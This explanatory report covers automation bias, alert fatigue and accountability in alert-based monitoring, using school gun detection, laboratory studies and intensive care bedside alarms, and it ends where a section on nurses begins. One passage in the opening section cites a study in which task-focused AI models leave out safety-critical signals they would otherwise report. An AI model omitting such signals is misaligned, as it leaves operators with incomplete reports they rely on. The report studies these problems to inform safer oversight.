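# Automation Bias and Human Accountability in Alert-Based Safety Monitoring

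## How an alert reaches a person, and what can go wrong

In alert-based monitoring, software monitors a camera or sensor feed and alerts a person only when it detects something. Schools use it to detect guns, hospitals to detect a failing heartbeat, and police forces to identify wanted people in a crowd. Some vehicles use a version of it to draw the driver's attention back to the road. The operator is the person who receives the alert and decides, or should decide, how to respond. The monitored person is the pupil, patient or passer-by in front of the sensor.

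These systems rely on software mostly because there are too many cameras for people to watch. The school system of Baltimore County, Maryland, has connected more than 7,000 cameras to a gun-detection product called Omnilert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). No school system could pay people to watch 7,000 screens, so the software watches them and a few people judge its alerts, using whatever evidence reaches them in whatever time they have.

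### From sensor to record

A gun alert in a school passes through most of the stages an alert can have. It begins with the sensor, here a camera, so the system cannot detect a gun in a bag or in a corridor without a camera. The software then gives each scene a detection score for how closely it resembles what the developers trained the software to find. Omnilert says its process analyses several video frames in sequence and checks the gun's position relative to the arm and hand to reduce false detections. A detector of this kind has a narrow target. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) measured how AI models given one specific task omit safety-critical signals that they would otherwise report, and its discussion predicts that people who over-trust the models will not challenge those omissions.

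If the score exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alert. If it does not, nothing happens, and no person looks at the scene.

The first person an alert reaches is a reviewer, who can confirm or cancel it. According to Omnilert's customer page *Real-Time Human Verification*, the reviewer receives a full still image, a close-up of the suspected gun, a short video clip and a map showing the location. Confirming the alert with one tap may call the police, lock the doors, sound alarms and send out mass notifications. The reviewer may be one of the customer's own security staff or work at a monitoring centre that the vendor supplies. Omnilert also offers to deliver alerts to a customer's security centre "verified or unverified", so in some installations the alert arrives there before anyone has checked it.

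The alert next reaches a local decision-maker, such as a head teacher, a ward nurse or a shift supervisor. This person usually knows the building and the people in it, and can sometimes go and look, but may not have the authority to act on what they know. In Baltimore County, trained staff in the Department of School Safety validate or cancel each alert, and only validated alerts should go to the police. Other administrators receive the same alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", so they can see an alert and worry about it without having any assigned part in the decision. In October 2025, the principal of Kenwood High School reported an alert to the school's police officer about eleven minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it.

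The responder, here a police officer, often has the least information. The officer who reached Kenwood was answering a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", as Baltimore County Public Schools put it. An uncertain pattern match in an image had become an unqualified claim that someone was armed, and the responder must decide within seconds how to approach that person.

The last step is to record the time, the image, the score, who reviewed the alert, what that person saw and did, and what turned out to be true. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Review from over the loop can handle large volumes but detects harm to an individual late. It also needs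 a record of actions rather than predictions, a point the book makes about AI agents but which applies to alerts too. A log of detections alone cannot show whether a reviewer looked for twenty seconds or for one. It also omits events the system missed, unless someone learns of them by other means and enters them.

Some settings don't have a separate person for each role. A bedside nurse or the driver of a car may be reviewer, decision-maker and responder at once. This saves time and lets that person check the alert directly against what is happening, but it also removes any second opinion.

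### Four outcomes and one threshold

Each scene either contains a gun or does not, and the software either raises an alert or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. A hit is an alert when there is a gun, and a miss is a gun without an alert. A false alert is an alert when there is no gun. A correct silence is no alert when there is no gun, and it is by far the most common outcome.

Lowering the threshold catches more guns but produces more false alerts. A better detector can reduce both missed guns and false alerts, but with any given detector someone has to decide how many of one to accept to reduce the other. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, observe that the system designer typically makes this choice, and that the best setting depends on the probability of danger, the consequences of each kind of error and the value of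 a correct response.

The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, determines how far an operator should believe an alert. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) use Bayes' theorem to derive it from the hit rate, the false-alert rate and the base rate, which is how often the dangerous event occurs among everything the system screens.

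Positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alert rate × (1 − base rate))]

When guns are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. In an invented example, a system screens 1,000,000 scenes a day, and one scene every 100 days contains a gun, so the base rate is one in 100 million. The software catches 95% of guns and raises a false alert on only one in 100,000 harmless scenes. Over 100 days, it produces about 1,000 false alerts and, on average, 0.95 true ones, so roughly one alert in 1,050 is real. A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 95% sensitive and wrong on only 0.001% of harmless scenes, but a reviewer would still see about ten false alerts a day and wait more than three months, on average, for a true one.

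If a good reviewer then checks these alerts, wrongly confirming 1% of the false ones and wrongly dismissing 1% of the true ones, about 10 false alerts and 0.94 true ones go on to the next person. The reviewer removes 990 false alerts and misses very few guns, but only roughly one confirmed alert in twelve is real. A police officer who hears "confirmed by a trained reviewer" and assumes there is a gun will therefore be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

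Changing the threshold does not remove the difficulty. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows show the same detector at different thresholds. All three settings are invented. The last column assumes the same reviewer in every row.

| Threshold | Guns caught by the software | False alerts in 100 days | Alerts that are real | Confirmed alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
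| Lower | 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,100 | 1 in 103 |
| As in the example | 95% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 12 |
| Higher | 80% | 100 | 1 in 126 | 4 in 9 |

That assumption makes the top row look better than it should, because a reviewer who has to clear a hundred false alerts a day is unlikely to keep the same error rate.

A second check would help a great deal if it were independent. If a local decision-maker had the same 1% error rate but used separate evidence, for instance by looking into the room, about nine in ten of the alerts that passed both checks would be real. But the second check may add almost nothing if that person looks at the same blurred still and already knows that the first person confirmed the alert, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes.

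### The errors people make

The reviewer's error rates, treated so far as fixed, depend in practice on the system, because people work differently alongside software. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong alert despite available evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a person misses an event because the system did not report it.

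*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) connects these errors to Joachim Meyer's distinction between two ways of following a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance is taking no action because the system is silent. Undue compliance produces commission errors, and undue reliance produces omission errors.

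Both definitions assume that the person has something besides the alert to go by, but in a long chain this is often untrue. A reviewer who confirms a false gun alert when the close-up plainly shows an umbrella has made a commission error. An officer who receives only the words "confirmed alert" has no contradicting evidence to overlook, so if the alert is false, the fault lies earlier in the chain. Omission errors are similar, because if nobody is assigned to check cameras that have raised no alert, a gun the system misses will stay missed however conscientious the staff are.

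Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real reliability justifies. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) find that definitions generally share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some optimal or normal rate, and performs worse as a result. The third element creates a problem, because if complacency exists only where an error followed, it cannot explain the error. Some researchers prefer to compare actual checking with an optimal rate, whether or not anything went wrong. This comparison is fairer to operators, but it requires working out the optimal rate first.

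Alberdi and colleagues cite the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that calling operators complacent blames them when the trouble often lies in the tool. Their case study of software that marks suspicious areas in breast X-rays supports the objection. The software helped some readers on some cases and led others into errors, and both effects could occur even when readers openly mistrusted it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest several reasons a reader might miss signs of disease that the software leaves unmarked. The reader may search less of the image, treat the absence of a mark as evidence of health (which the designers never intended), or demand stronger signs of disease before acting on an unmarked area. False marks can also do damage, because dismissing each one takes time and concentration away from the rest of the image. A more sensitive tool usually produces more false marks, so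 an apparent improvement can make the user's search worse even if the user never trusts the tool too much.

Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after long exposure to many that needed no action. Dixon and colleagues describe the closely related "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond more slowly as false alerts increase and, in extreme cases, ignore alerts altogether. Some discounting is sensible when most alerts are false, but it becomes dangerous when the operator stops examining the evidence that would distinguish the rare true alert from false ones.

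The invented system produces both over-trust and neglect, although they may look like opposite faults, one needing more suspicion and the other more confidence. A reviewer who cancelled every alert unseen would be right 99.9% of the time, and a guard who took every silence to mean safety would be wrong about once in two billion scenes. Because each habit is so rarely wrong, almost nothing in daily experience would correct it before the day a gun appears. Then the reviewer may cancel a true alert, or, if the software misses the gun, the guard may assume the scene is safe. One reviewer can have both habits, dismissing the familiar false alert from the same badly lit doorway and deferring to the software when an image is too unclear to judge.

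Human factors researchers call the over-trust misuse and the neglect disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual advice that people's trust should match the aid's actual reliability. Operators of an alert system need separate levels of trust for its alerts and its silences, because the two differ considerably in reliability. But people do not fully separate them. In laboratory tasks, Wiczorek and colleagues found that a low share of true alerts also made participants less willing to rely on the system's silence. An operator with a single gauge can respond to this doubt by watching the gauge, but an operator with thousands of cameras cannot watch them all.

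### Attention, and the task left over

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects, and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In their account, even competent people make these errors because they have several tasks to attend to. Manual tasks stop if nobody attends to them, while the automated task appears to carry on by itself, so people focus on the manual tasks and check the information behind the automated one less. This does no harm while the automation is right, and it frees effort for other work. Merritt and colleagues note that the strategy may be rational when the aid is highly reliable. When the automation fails, people either don't notice what it has left out or accept what it has got wrong.

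Merritt and colleagues report that two attempts to cure complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen failed. This suggests that a person can have a display in view and still give it little thought.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it, so a briefing is unlikely to solve the problem. In their model, how strongly a person shows these effects depends on how the person, the situation and the automation interact. A school or hospital can change the situation and the automation more easily than the person.

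The account ties complacency to competing tasks, so it fits less well when a professional reviewer in a monitoring centre has a single alert on the screen and nothing else to do. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of software that helps pathologists read tissue samples, reports that automation bias also occurs in single-task settings, where the difficulty of verifying the output may contribute. For a gun alert, that difficulty depends on image quality, distance and light, so reducing a reviewer's other work will not make an unclear image easier to judge.

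In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used the control rooms of industrial plants to explain why the work left to people is so hard. She argued that designers see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but leave behind whatever they cannot think how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, notably watching whether the automatic system works properly and taking over when it does not.

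Bainbridge wrote that vigilance research shows even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore watch for rare abnormalities, and this is the best argument for alert-based monitoring. But someone then has to notice when the alarm itself stops working, and an operator will not check it effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

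The second task gets harder when the system works well, because skills and the ability to recall knowledge fade without use. Operators also need to know what is currently going on. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in suddenly can act only on minimal information until they have had time to check and think, and people are worse at this kind of problem under time pressure.

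A first reviewer of gun alerts is in much the same position, arriving in the middle of a scene with a still image and a few seconds of video, and having to be quick. But Bainbridge thought that operators who handled frequent alarms would at least gain plenty of experience in controlling the process, whereas ten false alerts a day give a reviewer practice in recognising harmless objects such as umbrellas, but not guns, unless somebody supplies test images. Bainbridge also called it an impossible task to check a computer whose decisions are better than one's own. Many reviewers have an easier task, because a person can often see at a glance that an object the software has scored as a weapon is harmless. This advantage shrinks with a blurred image or a stranger's face, where a person may do no better than the software.

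### What the monitored person agreed to

The people on camera bear many of the consequences of monitoring, and even a system that works may lack their consent. Informed consent means that a person understands what the monitoring involves, agrees to it freely, and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. Pupils who must attend school, patients detained on a ward and passers-by with no other way to the station can seldom give it. A sign on the wall notifies people of the monitoring but does not obtain their consent. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom allows an organisation to rely instead on a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests that the rights of the monitored person do not outweigh. Sensitive data, such as health records or faces processed to identify people, need a further justification.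 When monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the organisation must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, which describes the monitoring and its purpose, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to people and sets out measures to reduce them. The assessment does not replace consent, but it is a natural place to estimate how many false alerts to expect from an alert system and who will have to face the response.

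### Who answers for the outcome

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences. Several parties make decisions about an alert, most of them long before it arrives. The operator is accountable for whether confirming or cancelling the alert was reasonable given the evidence on the screen, the time available and the instructions in force. It would be unfair to judge the operator by what became obvious afterwards or by information that only someone else received.

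The operator's employer is responsible for the conditions of that judgement, including the length of shifts, the number of alerts per person, training, and a clear rule about who may cancel an alert and who must be told. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Bainbridge similarly warned that, in process control, unless people know which tasks the computer is handling and how, the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

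The vendor is responsible for the product, including its error rates, its recommended settings and the accuracy of its advertising. To work out how many alerts will be real, a customer needs the hit rate, the false-alert rate and a realistic base rate. The buyer, such as a school district, hospital trust or police force, is responsible for deciding to monitor at all. It also chooses where to monitor, how to respond to an alert, and whether anyone reviews an alert before the response begins.

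One organisation can hold several of these roles. Baltimore County's school system bought the detector and also employs the people who review its alerts, while the police department employs the officers who respond. If a customer pays Omnilert for professional monitoring, Omnilert does the first review and is responsible for both the detector and how people check its alerts. Legislation does not always settle who is responsible. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires traceability and post-sale monitoring but does not resolve how responsibility is shared when a person and an AI system reach a decision together. If the contract does not settle it either, investigators start from the record, which usually includes the operator's name and the time of the decision. It includes the reasons for the threshold, the staffing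 level and the choice of response only if somebody wrote them down.

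## Experiments on operators who work with imperfect alerts

Much of the evidence on these errors comes from laboratories, where experimenters can decide when an automated aid will fail and count how often people follow it anyway. Schools and hospitals can seldom measure this.

### Students, a flight simulator and a faulty aid

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights, which lasted a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half worked from the gauges and map alone.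 The other half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this second group that the aid could be wrong or miss an event, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed to report six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events (41%), while those without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Both groups could see the same gauges, so the difference is good evidence that having the aid made people check them less.

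Commission errors were even more frequent. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that each one was wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. This figure has no comparison group because a person without an aid has no wrong instruction to follow.

The aid was still useful overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, participants with the aid gave about 83 correct responses, and those without it gave about 72. Across all 100 events, the averages were 89 and 84. The aid is therefore the better choice when all gauges are equally important, but it could be the wrong choice when a few events matter far more than the rest, as a real gun does among thousands of umbrellas.

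Excessive trust does not explain these results well. Participants thought the aid reported about 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%, so on average they underrated it and still followed its mistakes. Those who thought that the aid gave wrong instructions more often did make fewer errors. (Skitka's written summary states the opposite, but the table of correlations supports this version.) Participants who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

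In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether working with another person would reduce errors. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, and one also did multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the people working alone. Across the experiment, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six.

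### Why steady reliability is a problem

If people check an aid less because it usually works, the pattern of its failures should matter as well as their number. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with 40 participants, who each completed four 30-minute sessions on a simulated flight. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

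After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those using one whose reliability changed. One likely explanation is that changes in reliability prompt people to check the routine again. When reliability is constant, even if it is mediocre, people can decide early how much attention the routine needs and have no later prompt to reconsider.

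The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and participants detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or not. This fits the view that complacency comes from competition for attention. However, the sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought a motivated person could keep watching a quiet display.

Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more of an aid's failures when it failed more often, but even with the least reliable aid they did worse than people working by hand. They also cite eye-tracking research in which operators who missed an aid's errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process.

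Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who research human factors in aviation, doubt that "complacency" is the right word for this. As Alberdi and colleagues describe their argument, operators know the aid is imperfect but choose to depend on it anyway, to save effort for other work. Skitka's participants did follow the aid even though they underrated it. The idea that they were saving effort on the gauges for other work fits less well, because participants with the aid did no better on the joystick task than those without it and found the experiment just as difficult.

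### The X-ray with no marks on it

When a system gives no alert, operators can check less and can also take the lack of an alert as evidence that there is nothing to find. The clearest example comes from breast-screening software of the kind described earlier, which marks suspicious areas of an X-ray for a trained reader, who then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests.

A British clinical trial had already tested one such product with 50 readers and 180 cases, and found that it did not change their average accuracy. The trial contained too few software errors to study how they affected readers, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty were cancers, many of them chosen because the software had missed them. The software had marked ten cancers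 correctly, marked eleven only in the wrong place, and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers from the original trial judged these cases with the software's output.

They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. The cases might have been hard, so Alberdi and colleagues gave the same X-rays to 19 other readers without the software. Those readers recalled 68%. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each group.

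| Type of case | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software recalled fewer patients in every row, healthy or not, so part of the gap may reflect a general reluctance to recall patients in that group. Such reluctance cannot easily explain why the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers but 9 points, too small to be statistically significant, for correctly marked ones. Some of the cancers were probably invisible on an X-ray. After the researchers excluded six that experienced readers judged undetectable, readers with the software still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers (33%) than readers without it (54%).

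The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers designed the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Half the cases were cancers, far more than in real screening, and the software missed two-thirds of the cancers instead of about a third. However, the group using the software included twelve radiologists and the other group only six, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain the software group's poorer results.

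A missing mark could persuade an expert because it was unusual. The product averaged about two marks per case, most of them false, so readers could learn little from one more mark. But experience had taught them that a case with no marks was probably healthy. In the original trial, each set of 60 cases included six to eleven unmarked healthy cases and only one or two unmarked cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, which made it much riskier to assume that an unmarked case was healthy, but nobody had told the readers about the change.

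Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, concluded that readers seemed to treat the absence of software marks on ambiguous cases as evidence that there was no cancer. They called this arguably rational, because unmarked cases are nearly always normal. Some readers may therefore have noticed a suspicious area and then dismissed it, rather than failed to look. The effect occurred even though the trial's instructions told readers to examine the films in the normal way before turning to the software's output.

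Some readers also failed to notice how much worse the software had become. Only ten of the twenty returned the final questionnaire. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones. Operators may well welcome a system that raises fewer alerts without asking whether it now misses more.

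### Acting on alarms and relaxing in silence

In principle, compliance (acting on an alarm) should depend on false alarms, which give people a reason to doubt alarms, while reliance (relaxing when there is no alarm) should depend on misses, which give people a reason to doubt silence and keep checking for themselves.

Experiments support only part of this division. Dixon and colleagues gave students a tracking task and a monitoring task, with an aid that tended either to raise false alarms or to miss events. False alarms harmed overall performance more than misses did. They made participants less ready to act on an alarm and also less willing to relax when there was no alarm, whereas misses seemed to affect only the willingness to relax. One possible explanation is that every false alarm interrupts the operator, who soon learns that it was false, while the operator learns of a miss only by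 finding the event some other way.

To measure these tendencies, researchers need to separate how well people can see a danger from how readily they report one. Signal detection theory does this with two quantities. Sensitivity is the ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, and the criterion is the amount of evidence a person demands before calling something dangerous.

Sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

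Criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A person with a criterion of zero leans towards neither answer, and a person with a positive criterion leans towards "nothing there". Compliance is how far an alarm lowers someone's criterion, and reliance is how far silence, or an all-clear, raises it.

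Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, used these measures with 80 students in Tel Aviv. In a task that imitated factory inspection, participants looked at bars of varying length and decided whether each product was faulty. Half the products were. Participants first worked alone, then with an aid that showed a red or green cue. The cues were right 90% of the time for half the participants, which was better than people could manage on their own, and 70% of the time for the rest, which was worse. Each correct decision improved a participant's chance of winning a small cash prize, so participants had a reason to use a good aid and ignore a poor one.

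Participants relied too little on the better aid. They were about as confident in their own judgement as in the aid, although the aid outperformed them. They also let the worse aid influence them when they should have ignored it. Telling participants after each decision whether they had been right improved their use of the better aid but did not stop them using the worse one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a team member whose opinion deserves some weight, without working out who should be responsible for the decision.

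For a school or a police force, this means staff can trust the software too much or too little through the same habit of settling midway between its judgement and their own. It also makes "use your own judgement" a poor instruction, because people may not know whether their judgement is better than the software's.

### Rare dangers are easy to miss without any software

Some misses in alert systems have causes other than automation. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people searching images by eye are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, where participants had no automated aid, cutting the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold.

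When targets are rare, people do not seem to lose the ability to recognise them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion but no reliable change in sensitivity. In an invented example, a searcher who finds 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless images has a sensitivity of about 2.6 and a criterion of zero. If the searcher becomes more cautious about reporting a target, and now finds 70% of targets with false alarms on 2% of harmless images, sensitivity is still about 2.6. However, the criterion rises to about 0.76 and misses triple from 10% to 30%.

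Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory with two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs to identify an object as the target, and the other is how long the person searches before giving up. A reviewer who almost never sees a gun may need a clearer image to identify one. On some tasks, people also fall into a rhythm of pressing "absent" and answer too quickly.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which experienced breast-screening readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancers are rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common. In the meta-analysis, professionals and novices did not differ reliably. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are also less likely to notice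 road hazards when hazards are rare.

Only a few experiments use targets as rare as those in real monitoring. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of images. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results for rarer targets, from a game in which players search for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the invented gun-detection system of the previous section, about one alert in 1,050 was real, or roughly 0.1%. Players and security staff differ in many ways, including motivation, but it would be unwise to assume that a reviewer misses only 1% of real guns when they are that rare.

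Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the problem. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, because this feedback repeatedly showed them that targets were rare. Many real searchers get no such feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

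Alert-based monitoring software discards most harmless scenes, so real dangers are much more common among the images a person sees. This should help with the rare-target problem, but the problem still occurs among the alerts because most of them are false.

### How far the results carry

Skitka's participants were students earning course credit, and they spent little more than an hour on the task. Their aid failed on 12 of 100 events, whereas the hypothetical gun detector would miss a gun about once in five and a half years. The students could see the aid fail and become more careful, so laboratory work may underestimate how much people rely on the absence of an alert in daily use. But the students risked nothing by making mistakes, and a professional whose mistake could lead to a pupil's death or a disciplinary hearing may try harder.

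Professional pilots did not do obviously better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. This shows a gap between what trained people know and what they do under pressure, though shutting down an engine that might be on fire is easier to defend than pressing the wrong button. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using paper checklists.

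By contrast, a study of working air traffic controllers found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect. Controllers' radar systems alert them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined records of 495 such alerts, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not appear to ignore more true ones or respond to them more slowly. They did leave more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were true. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

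These controllers had two advantages that many operators lack. They were already watching the aircraft, so they could check an alert against what they knew of the traffic, and more than half of the alerts were true. A gun-alert reviewer who sees one true alert in a thousand, and has only a still image and a short clip to judge it by, is in a far weaker position. The study gives good reason not to assume that false alerts always make people careless, but it doesn't show that they are harmless where operators cannot see the situation for themselves.

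Newer AI aids have not removed automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is not comparable with the 65% in Skitka's experiment, because the pathologists gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and Skitka counted only occasions when the aid was wrong. The pattern is still the same, with better performance on average but some errors that people would not have made alone.

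Recent work also examines aids that get worse without warning, as the breast-screening software in effect did. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyses a 2026 experiment in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid whose reliability dropped. Earlier work measured when people first reported a failure. The new analysis estimates how much reliability the aid must lose, within a given period of monitoring, before there is a 50% chance that someone reports a failure. The same measurement would be useful for a camera system, where a software update, a new lamp or a dirty lens could reduce the number of alerts and lead staff to think the building had become safer.

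## Hospital bedside alarms that are mostly false

Hospitals began monitoring patients' hearts electronically in the late 1960s. Some have since logged every alarm in their intensive care units or filmed nurses responding, so there is evidence about alert fatigue among professionals doing their ordinary work.

### How a heartbeat becomes an alarm

An intensive care monitor measures the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest, and blood oxygen through a separate sensor. It can also estimate breathing from the electrodes. Its software raises an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate stays outside a set limit for a few seconds, when the heartbeat resembles a dangerous rhythm, or when it detects a fault such as a detached electrode. Some alarms beep until somebody silences them, and others appear only as text on the screen.

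The limits start at default values, which suit some patients badly. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient at the University of California, San Francisco, whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute because of a persistent irregular rhythm. The hospital's default upper limit was 130. Nobody raised it or changed the irregular rhythm alarm to a text message, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, most of them for a condition the staff already knew about.

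Movement causes many other false alarms. The shaking from toothbrushing can make the signal look like ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The five electrodes give seven views of the heart, called leads. Sometimes one lead shows a normal heartbeat while the other six seem to show an emergency. The San Francisco monitors displayed only two leads, so a nurse might have to print all seven to find the normal one.

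A loose electrode can cause false alarms and also prevent true ones. If the signal stays too noisy, the monitor stops checking for abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones, and sounds a warning that it has stopped.

Some alarms no longer serve a medical purpose. Doctors in the 1960s thought that certain extra heartbeats led to fatal rhythms, and nurses gave drugs to suppress the extra beats. A trial published in 1989 found more deaths with such drugs than with a placebo, and doctors no longer regard the extra beats alone as a reason to act. The San Francisco monitors still reported them almost 855,000 times in one month of 2013, though only as silent messages.

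### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

Those messages come from a complete log that Drew and colleagues kept of 77 beds in five adult units during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Of these, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The hospital's ethics committee waived patient consent because all intensive care patients are monitored anyway and the recording did not affect their treatment.

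Four nurse-researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm that the hospital considered important enough to sound aloud. They looked at all seven ECG leads, the medical record, and blood pressure and oxygen where available. Pairs of them agreed on 95% of the 300 alarms they both judged. Of all the alarms checked, 88.8% were false, so the positive predictive value was about 11%.

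That figure applies only to the six types, and a single patient produced 45% of the alarms checked because their heartbeat registered so weakly in most leads that the software kept failing to count it. The share of false alarms also varied by type, from 97% for one kind of slow rhythm to 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A nurse who had learned to expect nine false alarms in ten would be badly wrong about ventricular fibrillation alarms, about two-thirds of which were true.

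Only 9% of the false alarms that Drew and colleagues studied occurred with a poor signal, which suggests that better electrode care, a solution they had considered, would not solve the problem. Brief movements in an otherwise clear signal seemed to cause many of the false alarms. Better software might help more than electrode care, because in 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one lead.

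Even true alarms often needed no action. The researchers counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the length at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three with do-not-resuscitate orders. A nurse would have difficulty telling these 12 alarms from the other 156 at first because they all began in the same way. The researchers checked only alarms, so they could not determine how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

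### Nurses on film

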